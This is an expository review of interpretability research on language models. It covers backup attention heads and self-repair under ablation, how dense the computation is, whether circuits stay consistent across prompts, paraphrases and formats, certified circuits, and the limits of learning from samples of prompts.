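A part is necessary for an answer if the model loses the answer without it. It is sufficient if restoring it alone brings back a missing answer. Many parts are neither, and only raise the answer's score a little. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates, which correspond roughly to these cases. Each input to an AND gate is necessary, each input to an OR gate is sufficient, and each input to an ADDER gate contributes a share. Standard methods for finding circuits often detect OR gates only partially, because removing one input changes nothing while the other still works. To address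 this, the paper combines experiments that disrupt parts with experiments that restore them.

### The indirect-object task and its backup heads

In the best-known example of this problem, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary, and the model scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues measured the margin between the two names' scores, which averaged 3.56.

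They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that John appears twice, and others use that information to steer attention away from John. Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two more heads instead lower the score of the name they attend to.

To check that they had not missed any copies, the team ablated all three name movers at once. The margin fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, which the team named backup name movers, were now supplying the name. In normal runs, four of these eight closely resembled the name movers, while the others behaved differently, for example by attending to both names equally. Similarly, the model still did well when the researchers removed any one MLP layer except the first, but it could not do the task when they removed every MLP layer after the first.

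The 26 heads, which include the backups, achieve 87% of the full model's margin on their own. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was complete, meaning that it would perform about as well as the full model whenever the same heads were removed from both. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or a whole class, such as the name movers. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest mismatch, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original margin. The full model evidently has other ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

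### When either of two pathways is enough

Removing parts of a network one at a time can be misleading. For example, suppose pathways A and B both carry the correct name to a later part of the network, which responds almost fully to either signal alone and only slightly more to both together.

| Pathways left working | Margin for the correct answer | Drop from the normal run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5.0 | 0 |
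| B only | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| A only | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0 | 5.0 |

A researcher who ablates each pathway separately finds drops of 0.2 and 0.3 and might dismiss both as unimportant, although together they account for the entire margin. The difference is the interaction between them:

interaction(A, B) = drop(A and B) − drop(A) − drop(B) = 5.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 4.5

Restoring pathways has the opposite problem. When neither pathway works, restoring A alone brings back 4.7 of the margin and restoring B alone brings back 4.8. These add up to 9.5, nearly twice the full margin. So there is no single correct answer to how much of the result A caused.

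GPT-2 small behaves somewhat like this. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the name-mover experiment on their own sentences, and the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When they removed the eight backups as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Testing every combination of parts would solve the problem, but there are too many. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. If three pathways can each produce the answer, even testing every pair would miss them. A set of *n* parts has 2^*n* subsets, which for 144 heads is about 2 × 10^43. Even the 26-head circuit has 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a selection. A replacement model with 30 million features has about 450 trillion pairs.

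Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone as an irrelevant part, so no score based only on those measurements can tell the two apart. They remove a known set of parts and then look for other parts whose ablation does more damage than it did before the removal. This captures the combined interactions between each candidate and the removed set without testing every subset.

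The method is good at finding the backups of a well-understood circuit but much less reliable elsewhere. On the indirect-object task, it ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the undisturbed model. The figure dropped to 40% when the team removed other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups belong specifically to the name movers. But researchers must already know which heads to remove, and across twelve tests covering several mechanisms, the method's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the amount of repair each head did.

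### Self-repair beyond one task

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that a larger model also compensates for missing parts. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays professionally, and compared two quantities for every layer. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

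For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers that depend on it. After the team ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. These changes were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

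Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns to work without them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so self-repair must have another cause, at least in that model.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text. One of their main experiments ran the open model Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. They defined

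self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's score.

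Possibly 30% of this repair involves no other head or neuron. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number *S* that reflects the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the new divisor *S*′ is smaller and everything that remains gets larger. If no other part responds,

change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × old score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

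If the old score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Rescaling alone offsets more than half of the expected 0.5-point loss.

Self-repair is a bigger problem for measuring how much each part of a model contributes than for finding a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires identifying the important parts, and some parts matter so much more than others that they usually stand out even after partial repair. They also observe informally that induction heads, which continue repeated text, don't seem to be repaired at all.

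### Spare pathways or released brakes

A small drop after an ablation doesn't always mean that a second pathway exists. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct answer's score and a later neuron reacts to the head by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's reaction, so the score falls by 0.3 rather than 1. The neuron has only stopped subtracting, although the network seems to have repaired 0.7 of the damage. Rushing and Nanda found neurons of this kind in the late layers of several models.

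Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that released brakes explain self-repair in general. Their main experiments used four open models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers turned down the signal from these neurons in steps instead of deleting it. On their scale, λ = 1 is the signal's normal value, λ = −1 is its value for a matching statement with the opposite truth, and λ = 0 is halfway between them. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict.

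A backup that switches on when the signal fails would stay at its resting level for a while and then jump. The researchers found roughly straight lines instead:

contribution = baseline + γ × λ

Of the 81 later units tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had a negative γ, so they contributed more to the correct verdict as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the contributions at settings in between fairly well. The units were therefore already responding to the core neurons in normal runs. On the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, all with a negative γ.

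Gong and colleagues' measurements of the backup name movers partly fit this account. Together, these heads already contributed 0.57 to the margin before any ablation, so they were never completely idle. Their contribution rose in stages as the researchers removed more name movers, reaching 1.68 once the name movers were gone. But when the researchers removed the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' extra output was helping to supply the name. For this task, at least, the model has a second route to the answer, even if it doesn't switch on suddenly.

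It is less clear how widely the brake explanation applies, because Ahmad and colleagues ran most of their tests on a single task and chose units to study based on whether they promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood.

Parts of a model often counteract each other even when nothing has been ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write into the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The cosine similarity between neighbours was typically between −0.15 and −0.3, whereas unrelated directions in a stream of 4,096 numbers would have a similarity close to 0. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's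 backup name movers. In the other five families, a layer's output is a poor guide to what reaches the answer, because the next layer may undo some of it.

### States the network never enters

Many of these results face the same objection. Ablation can put a network into an internal state that no input would produce and that training did not prepare it for. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repair themselves deliberately, but after finding the rescaling effect, they warned that many cases of self-repair might be side effects of the experiment.

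This objection applies most strongly to zero ablation. Zero is an arbitrary value, and as Wang and colleagues note, later parts of the network may rely on a head's average output being there. Zero ablation also doesn't reliably remove information. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, the neutral value is 3, and setting the neuron to 0 corresponds to λ = −3. That pushes the network well past its normal state for a false statement.

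Researchers have several ways to reduce the problem:

- **Mean ablation over chosen texts.** Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name appears twice and keeps the rest.
- **Resample ablation.** The replacement is a value the model really produces, though it may still clash with the rest of the run. Results also depend on which text supplies the value, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts.
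- **Optimal ablation.** Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed this in 2024. It uses whichever constant does the least damage on average, so that the remaining damage reflects lost information more than a badly chosen replacement.
- **Freezing the final rescaling.** This stops the network from amplifying what is left.

These methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. For one head in a small Pythia model, Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where the head mattered most. Zero ablation shrank the residual stream on all of them, mean ablation on 99% and resample ablation on 91%. Freezing the rescaling is a stricter test. When Gong and colleagues did this, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance and became easier to distinguish from other heads.

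### How much of the network an answer needs

Researchers can also look for the smallest part of the network that still gives the same output. Two studies by largely the same team did this and reached very different results. *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, February 2026) concluded that language models generally use dense computation, spread over much of the network. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (May 2026) reported that a tiny core is enough to recover the most likely next token.

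Both studies treat a forward pass as a graph. The nodes are the states of the residual stream at each position, and the edges are everything that feeds into them: each head's transfer from one position to another, each MLP output, and the stream carried over from the previous step. A 100-token input to a model with 32 layers of 32 heads gives about five million edges. The researchers score each edge by the size of the numbers it adds. They work backwards from the final position, keep the highest-scoring edges, set the others to zero and run the model again. The error is the total variation distance between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

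error = ½ × Σ |original probability − new probability|, summed over all tokens

If the original gives two names 60% and 40% and the reduced network gives them 50% each, the error is 0.1.

| | February study | May study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters | 10, with about 7 to 14 billion |
| Score of an edge | Size of what it adds | Its share of everything arriving at the same node |
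| Search | Keep every connected edge above a threshold | Add the best available edge until the budget runs out |
| Edges needed for the top token | About 30% (one 7-billion-parameter model) | About 0.1% |

In the first study, the error fell steadily as the subgraph grew, with no point at which a small core was suddenly enough. In the second, it fell in two phases. During what the researchers call the construction phase, between 0.01% and 1% of the edges, each addition made a large difference, and by the end the subgraph reproduced 40–60% of the probability mass. In the refinement phase that followed, matching more of the distribution took around ten times as many edges. The small core built during construction came mostly from early layers, while refinement relied more on attention heads in later layers.

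The three-hundredfold difference for the top token probably comes from the search method. The earlier score, raw size, favours places where all the updates are large, while the later score compares each edge only with its competitors. Kervadec and colleagues don't discuss the earlier result in the May paper, but they say that their search gives only an upper bound on the smallest adequate subgraph. A better search can lower that bound, as this one seems to have done, so the February figures are weak evidence that the computation has to be dense. The new score is still only a proxy, because a large update has little influence on the answer if the next layer reverses it. Both studies also use zero ablation, which for a subgraph with 0.1% of the edges means removing the other 99.9%.

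The studies' findings are more consistent on which inputs use more of the network. Models use more when the next token is rare and, to a lesser extent, when the prediction is uncertain. In the May study, the correlation between the amount of computation and the frequency of the predicted token ranged from −0.22 to −0.45 across models. The correlation with uncertainty averaged 0.22. Inputs that required more computation in one model also tended to require more in others, with an average correlation of 0.52. In the February study, more context reduced the amount of computation in three of five models and made little difference in the other two.

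None of these results is a direct count of pathways. The small core still contains about 5,000 edges for a 100-token input, and these could form one elaborate pathway or hundreds of simple ones. Finding one sufficient subgraph doesn't rule out another that would work just as well, and Kervadec and colleagues suggested in February that a sparse circuit may be one of many redundant pathways. The best evidence for many pathways is the rate of improvement during the refinement phase, which led the researchers to suggest that relatively independent paths each add a little. That would apply mainly to the finer details of the output, and most of all to rare or uncertain tokens.

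The May study also did the reverse, removing the selected attention and MLP edges and keeping the rest. Removing fewer than 0.01% of the edges changed the output little, so the network can usually do without a few of its largest updates. Beyond that, the error quickly became very high. If the network had a complete spare route to the same output that used none of the selected edges, removing them should not have caused such a large error.

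## Comparison studies: whether an explanation of one prompt holds for the next

If several pathways can produce the same answer, rewording the prompt slightly might change which ones the model relies on. Comparison studies look for such changes by finding circuits on many prompts and measuring how much the circuits overlap.

### How to compare two circuits

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index. It divides the number of parts that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

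J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose circuit A contains heads 1, 2, 3 and 4, and circuit B contains heads 3, 4, 5 and 6. They share two of the six distinct heads, so J = 2/6 = 0.33. The figures below can therefore look low even for circuits that have half their heads in common.

Whether a score is high also depends on the size of the circuits. Two random circuits will have an index of about 0.05 if each contains 10% of a model's parts, and about 0.005 if each contains 1%. The score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. Jermyn and Gurnee, in *Features & In-context learning*, compared the features active on a text with those active on its translation, and found that the overlap grew as the texts got longer. One explanation they offer is that spurious activations dominate the score.

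Overlap also doesn't measure whether a circuit performs the task it was found for, so researchers run two further tests. To test transfer, they find a circuit on one set of prompts, disable everything outside it, and check whether the circuit alone still gives the full model's answers on another set. To test specificity, they remove the circuit for a task such as addition and check whether the model gets worse at addition in particular. If it gets just as much worse at everything else, the circuit may be important, but it doesn't explain how the model adds.

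### Large parts, neurons and features

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured consistency and specificity in five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. For each task, they used 1,000 prompts to find circuits and another 200 to measure accuracy.

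Copying activations for every part separately would take too long, so they used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once. Each prompt has a partner that differs in some way that changes the answer. A part's score is

score = (difference in its activation between the two prompts) × (sensitivity of the answer to that activation)

They calculated the sensitivity with two established methods, EAP-IG and RelP. A prompt's circuit is the top-scoring 10% of parts, and the task's circuit is the set of parts that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If a prompt's circuit has 20 parts and the task's circuit includes 15 of them, that prompt's reuse is 75%.

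For specificity, they compared the accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit with the average loss when they removed each of the other five tasks' circuits:

specificity gap = loss from own circuit − average loss from other tasks' circuits

| Parts | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
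| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of large components are therefore consistent from prompt to prompt but barely specific to a task, while neuron circuits are specific to a task but vary greatly between prompts. The researchers used zero ablation and found the same pattern with mean ablation.

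Some of the consistency in the Gemma models arises because they have few MLP layers. Gemma 2 2B has 234 large components, so a prompt's circuit contains about 24. EAP-IG selects mostly MLP layers, and the model has only 26 of them. Any two sets of 24 drawn from the same 26 must share at least 22, whatever the task. The Llama and Qwen circuits contain more attention heads and overlap less across tasks, but their specificity gaps under EAP-IG are also close to zero, so the finding doesn't depend on Gemma.

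In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One of the heads sent 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the prompt itself, which does not look like a step in solving any particular problem. Such shared components cast doubt on how people have interpreted some earlier results. A 2024 study of GPT-2 Medium, described in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), found that the circuits for the indirect-object task and a task about coloured objects share about 78% of their most important heads. This suggests a common algorithm, but Li and Subramani point out that a model might need the same parts for every task, related or not.

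Reuse of neurons is low, but higher than chance. If each prompt's top 10% were random, practically no neuron would appear in half the lists. The neurons that recur make up only about 4% of a prompt's circuit, but removing them lowers accuracy by about half its original level, beyond the drop from removing as many random neurons. So most tasks seem to have a small common core, surrounded by a much larger set of neurons that changes with the prompt. The indirect-object task is an exception, since removing its core leaves accuracy unchanged.

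Features are supposed to stand for single concepts, but they did not combine the specificity of neurons with the consistency of large components in Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tested them. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits, with a gap of 28.3% of the original accuracy against 29.7%. They were only a little more consistent, with an average reuse of 17.3% against 9.4%, and most of that improvement came from addition. Reuse for large components was at least 91% on every task. Feature circuits were smaller than neuron circuits, with 226 units on average instead of 2,242.

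The indirect-object task shows that looking only at what prompts have in common can mislead. Removing all 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top features made the correct name more than 100,000 times less likely, although this also removed at least four times as many features. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ between prompts.

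### Families of circuits within one task

Most studies average over many prompts to find one circuit per task. If the model handles some prompts differently, the average may describe a mixture that the model never uses. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) instead traces a separate circuit for each prompt.

The researchers wrote 3,000 prompts for the indirect-object task, with 100 examples for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. If Mary is the indirect object and John is the repeated name, one order begins "When Mary and John" and the other begins "When John and Mary". They ran the prompts on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and traced every prompt that each model answered correctly.

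Their method starts with the parts of the model that directly raise the score of the correct name. For each attention head among them, it breaks earlier parts' contributions to the residual stream into separate signals. It removes the most influential signals one after another until the head's attention to the relevant word falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and the method repeats the search on the parts that wrote them.

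No model had a single circuit for the task. The circuits fell into families, but the families differed between models. In GPT-2 Small, the main division was between the two orders of names. Pythia-160M is similar in size and design, but its circuits grouped mainly by wording, with little sign of a split by order. The grouping was weakest in Gemma, where circuits from the same template were barely more alike than circuits from the whole set. A few families might summarise GPT-2's behaviour on this task quite well, but this seems less likely for Gemma, the largest of the three models.

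Franco and colleagues represent each family by the traced circuit that is closest on average to the others in it. When they compared these representatives, they found that some signals followed the same route in different families, and that in some places different heads played similar roles. Two circuits can therefore have different parts and still carry out much the same steps.

Studies of other tasks have found similar divisions. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) traced how GPT-2 Small matches a verb to its subject. The templates fell into two groups, and their circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between the two.

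*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether circuits transfer between variants of a task, which is more informative than comparing their parts. The researchers created variants of several tasks, found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant. Circuits containing 5% of the model's edges transferred in fewer than half of the pairs. For some pairs, including variants of the indirect-object task in all three models tested, neither circuit could explain the model's behaviour on the other variant. This is good evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for the two variants, although a circuit might also fail to transfer because the 5% limit excluded parts that mattered only for the other variant.

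### Paraphrases of a single question

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for a circuit for one exam question at a time, and found that the circuit from a paraphrase sometimes explained the model's processing of the original question better than the circuit from the original did. This is surprising because one would expect a model to treat two phrasings of the same question in nearly the same way, even if it treats templates with different grammar differently.

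The first test applied the standard method, EAP-IG, to astronomy questions in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which has 386,713 edges, or connections. The circuit for a question needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the total, before it did better than edges chosen at random. The model may use a quarter of its edges to answer such a question, or the method may be bad at choosing them.

To find out, they had another model write nine paraphrases of each question. They scored the edges on the original and on each paraphrase, built ten circuits, tested all ten on the original question and kept the best. They rated each circuit by how closely it matched the model's preference for the correct option:

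faithfulness = 1 − |model's margin − circuit's margin| / |model's margin − margin without the question|

with a minimum of 0. The last term comes from replacing the question with a generic request to choose an answer. If the model's margin is 4 with the question and 0 without it, a circuit with a margin of 3 scores 0.75. So does a circuit with a margin of 5, because overshooting is also a failure to match the model.

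On the exam questions, the best of the ten circuits reached an average score of about 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model. The standard method needed about 200,000 edges for the same score, so the circuits had looked dense mostly because the edges were poorly selected. In Llama 3 8B, 5,000 edges, or 0.3% of the model, reached a score of 0.4 on astronomy questions.

Wu and Barez choose the best circuit by testing candidates on the question it should explain, so some of its success may be luck. Luck alone doesn't account for it, because when they drew ten random circuits and kept the best, the score stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. In a more revealing control, they added random noise to the original question's scores instead of paraphrasing it. This also produced small, faithful circuits for the astronomy questions, though real paraphrases needed fewer edges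 to do as well. If noise can produce a better circuit, two paraphrases can have different circuits even when the model handles them the same way.

The circuits also overlap considerably. For one randomly chosen indirect-object sentence, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges each: one from the sentence itself, five from variants, and one averaged over 1,000 sentences. All seven shared 66 edges. Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one from the original sentence, so studying that sentence alone would have missed them. The average Jaccard index between circuits was about 0.3, which corresponds to about 230 shared edges between two circuits, compared with about eight expected by chance.

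*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that grade text and includes a control that many paraphrase tests lack. The researchers traced how Qwen2.5-7B rates whether one statement follows from another. When they reworded the instruction, the new circuit of 200 edges overlapped with the old one by 74.9%. Two circuits found with the same instruction, but on different halves of the data, overlapped by only 65–70%, so rewording changed the circuit no more than drawing new examples did. Renaming the labels in the prompt, for instance from "Premise:" to "Statement A:", did change the circuit, lowering the overlap by a further 10–25 percentage points.

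### Twelve prompts completed by "during"

Attribution graphs raise the same problem, but the parts to compare are a transcoder's features. Ameisen and colleagues often label a feature by the word it promotes, as in "say 'during'". To check whether such a label describes something general, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for features active on all of them.

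They found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, perhaps because each stands for a particular kind of context in which "during" is the next word. Researchers call this feature splitting. Larger transcoders seemed to make the splitting worse, since their features were less general, but a smaller transcoder would capture less of the model's computation. Li and Subramani found a weaker effect in Gemma 2 2B. With four times as many features, reuse fell slightly for addition and stayed the same for the two other tasks they checked.

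Twelve prompts are enough to show that this transcoder has no universal "during" feature, but the model may still have a common mechanism for saying "during" that the transcoder has divided into many features. Grouping related features into supernodes can help with this, though Ameisen and colleagues admit that supernodes make it harder to study whether a mechanism generalises, because different features in a group may be active on different prompts.

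Grouping can also hide real differences, because features that look alike can have different effects on the model's behaviour. An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, describes a prompt asking for the colour of grass. Two of the active features could easily be grouped together because they respond to similar texts about the colour green and promote similar words.

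### When a circuit predicts performance on new inputs

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found that a circuit identified on one kind of input helps predict how well the model does on another, at least in arithmetic. If circuits were specific to each prompt, this should not be possible.

One study gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, it scored the MLP neurons by attribution patching, averaged the scores over all problems and kept the top 1%.

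| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the model's circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An index of 0.145 means the two circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. This overlap is modest, but nearly 30 times what chance would produce. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate. Across the 13 models, the correlation was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though with so few models the Italian result could be chance.

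The circuit also helped predict which individual problems a model would get right. De Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the digit circuit's neurons on each verbal problem. In English, this total was significantly related to correctness in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of 0.38. The total predicted failure more reliably than success, because models nearly always failed when it was low and still often failed, though less so, when it was high.

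Attribution patching is an approximation, so the researchers also copied the digit circuit's actual activations from a problem into a run on its partner, the same problem with every plus and minus swapped. The more this restored the original answer, the more likely the model was to solve the original problem. The relationship was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much stronger than for random neurons.

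A simple measure of the model's uncertainty still predicted success at least as well as the circuit did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the uncertainty measure accounted for 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English and the circuit for 11.0%. In Spanish, the figures were 20.4% and 5.3%. The circuit did add information that the uncertainty measure lacked, but it has to come from problems the model can solve. When the team built one from failed sums in digits, it predicted little or nothing about sums in words. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why the method works, and sharing neurons doesn't prove that the formats share an algorithm.

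These results are compatible with the low reuse of neurons that Li and Subramani found. Averaging over 2,000 problems identifies the neurons that matter across the task, even if few of them rank near the top on any one problem.

Some attention heads also appear to do the same job for very different prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied heads whose output can be translated into words that describe the task. The researchers gave each task either as a written instruction or as a series of examples, and on average 73% of these heads were the same for both. One head in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produces words related to "cities" when the task is to name capitals, in either style of prompt. When the task is to name the maker of a product, the same head produces words related to "companies". A comparison that only lists heads would count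 this head as shared between the two tasks without showing that its output differs.

### What a stability certificate guarantees

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to remove the variation instead of explaining it. Their procedure, which works with any method of finding circuits, deletes each example in the dataset with a fixed probability and finds a circuit from those that remain. In their tests on image-recognition networks, that probability was typically 60%. The procedure does this 1,000 times and records how often each part appears. It certifies parts that appear in more than 95% of the runs as in the circuit, and parts absent from more than 95% as out. It abstains on the rest and leaves them out of the final circuit.

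Anani and colleagues prove a bound on how many changes to the dataset a certified decision can withstand, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one example:

number of changes = log(1.5 − τ) / log(*p*), rounded down

Here τ is the required share of votes and *p* is the probability of deleting an example. With τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, the result is 1.17, so the default certificate covers one change.

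The bound holds because replacing one example can only affect the 40% of runs that keep it, so a part that appeared in 95% of runs must still appear in at least 55%. With two replacements, up to 64% of runs could be affected, and the part might lose its majority. The bound guarantees that the part stays in more than half of the runs, which is a weaker condition than the 95% it needs to enter the circuit. Covering more replacements requires deleting more examples. The most replacements the paper reports covering is 59, which at the same 95% threshold means deleting about 99% of the dataset in each run.

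The procedure estimates the votes from a limited number of runs, so the certificate holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty. It covers only the parts on which the procedure made a decision, and only changes to the examples used to find the circuit. The procedure would also certify a mistake that the circuit-finding method made on every subset of the data, so the certificate doesn't guarantee that the circuit describes the mechanism the model really uses. Nor does it guarantee that the circuit will work on new inputs or that a different method would find the same one.

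In experiments on GPT-2 Small, certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary circuits on the indirect-object task while using 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for ordinary circuits. On a harder version of the task with unfamiliar prompts, certified circuits reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for ordinary circuits with about the same number of edges.

In the most dramatic result, certified circuits recognised 94% of a set of unusually difficult photographs, while the complete network recognised only 7%. But each circuit was found for one class of object and tested only on images of that class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. A circuit that succeeds where the network fails may contain useful knowledge about crocodiles, but it can't faithfully explain why the network got those pictures wrong.

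### The model, the method or the unit

Explanations can vary between prompts because the model works differently on each one, because the method makes errors, or because researchers have divided the model into unsuitable parts. The evidence suggests that all three contribute.

In Li and Subramani's comparison, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. When they used EAP-IG and RelP on the same task, the two circuits of large components overlapped with an average Jaccard index of only 0.23. When they used EAP-IG on two different tasks, the index was 0.56. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied the settings of one method on one task in GPT-2 Small, and only 7 of the 464 edges that it ever selected appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Still, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found circuits to be more stable than random circuits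 of the same size, with an instability score of 0.27 under reasonable changes to the analysis, compared with 0.42 for the random ones.

The unit of comparison can make two explanations look more or less alike than they are. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found circuits of features in Gemma 2 2B from two random draws of examples. For sycophancy, the edges of the two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.58. Combining the features in each layer into a single direction gave almost the same direction for both draws, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. Some of that agreement comes from averaging, which smooths out differences, but the combined directions also changed the model's behaviour by similar amounts.

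Neither explanation accounts for everything. Franco and colleagues used the same method and prompts on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, and one model's circuits grouped by the order of the names while the other's grouped by wording. Random errors would not line up with the templates this way. Li and Subramani found that reuse also changed during training in OLMo-2-1B, an open model with saved copies from throughout its training. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. It is reasonable to conclude that small models use different mechanisms for different templates. Differences between the circuits of two close paraphrases are much weaker evidence of this, because new examples or a little noise can change a circuit just as much.

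One experiment could separate these causes by combining controls that the existing studies use one at a time. Researchers would take two templates for the same task, split the prompts for each into random halves, and find a circuit for every half, using at least two methods and several kinds of unit. If circuits from different templates overlap as much as circuits from two halves of the same template, the variation comes from sampling and the method. If the circuits have different parts but those parts write the same information into the residual stream, the variation comes from the choice of unit.

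To show that the model itself uses different mechanisms, the researchers would have to remove the parts found only in template A's circuit and see performance drop on A but not on B, then remove the parts found only in B's circuit and see the reverse. They would also have to remove any backups, which could otherwise hide the damage. Li and Subramani tried a simpler version of this test on whole tasks, using large components. Of the six tasks, only addition passed. Without the components found only in addition's circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the supposedly exclusive components either did at least as much harm to other tasks or had little effect.

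## Theory: what samples can and cannot determine

Better controls would remove much of the noise from comparisons between prompts. Even with perfect tools, researchers could examine only a limited number of prompts, and several explanations could still fit the same records. Researchers can use simple arithmetic to calculate how much they can learn from a given number of prompts.

### How rare a mechanism can be and stay hidden

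Suppose a mechanism acts on a fraction *p* of all prompts, and researchers draw *n* prompts at random. Then

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a mechanism acts on one prompt in a million, a sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including a case. Researchers would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance. At an hour per attribution graph, one person would need 1,500 working years to study them all. Yet a model that answers a billion prompts would use the mechanism about a thousand times.

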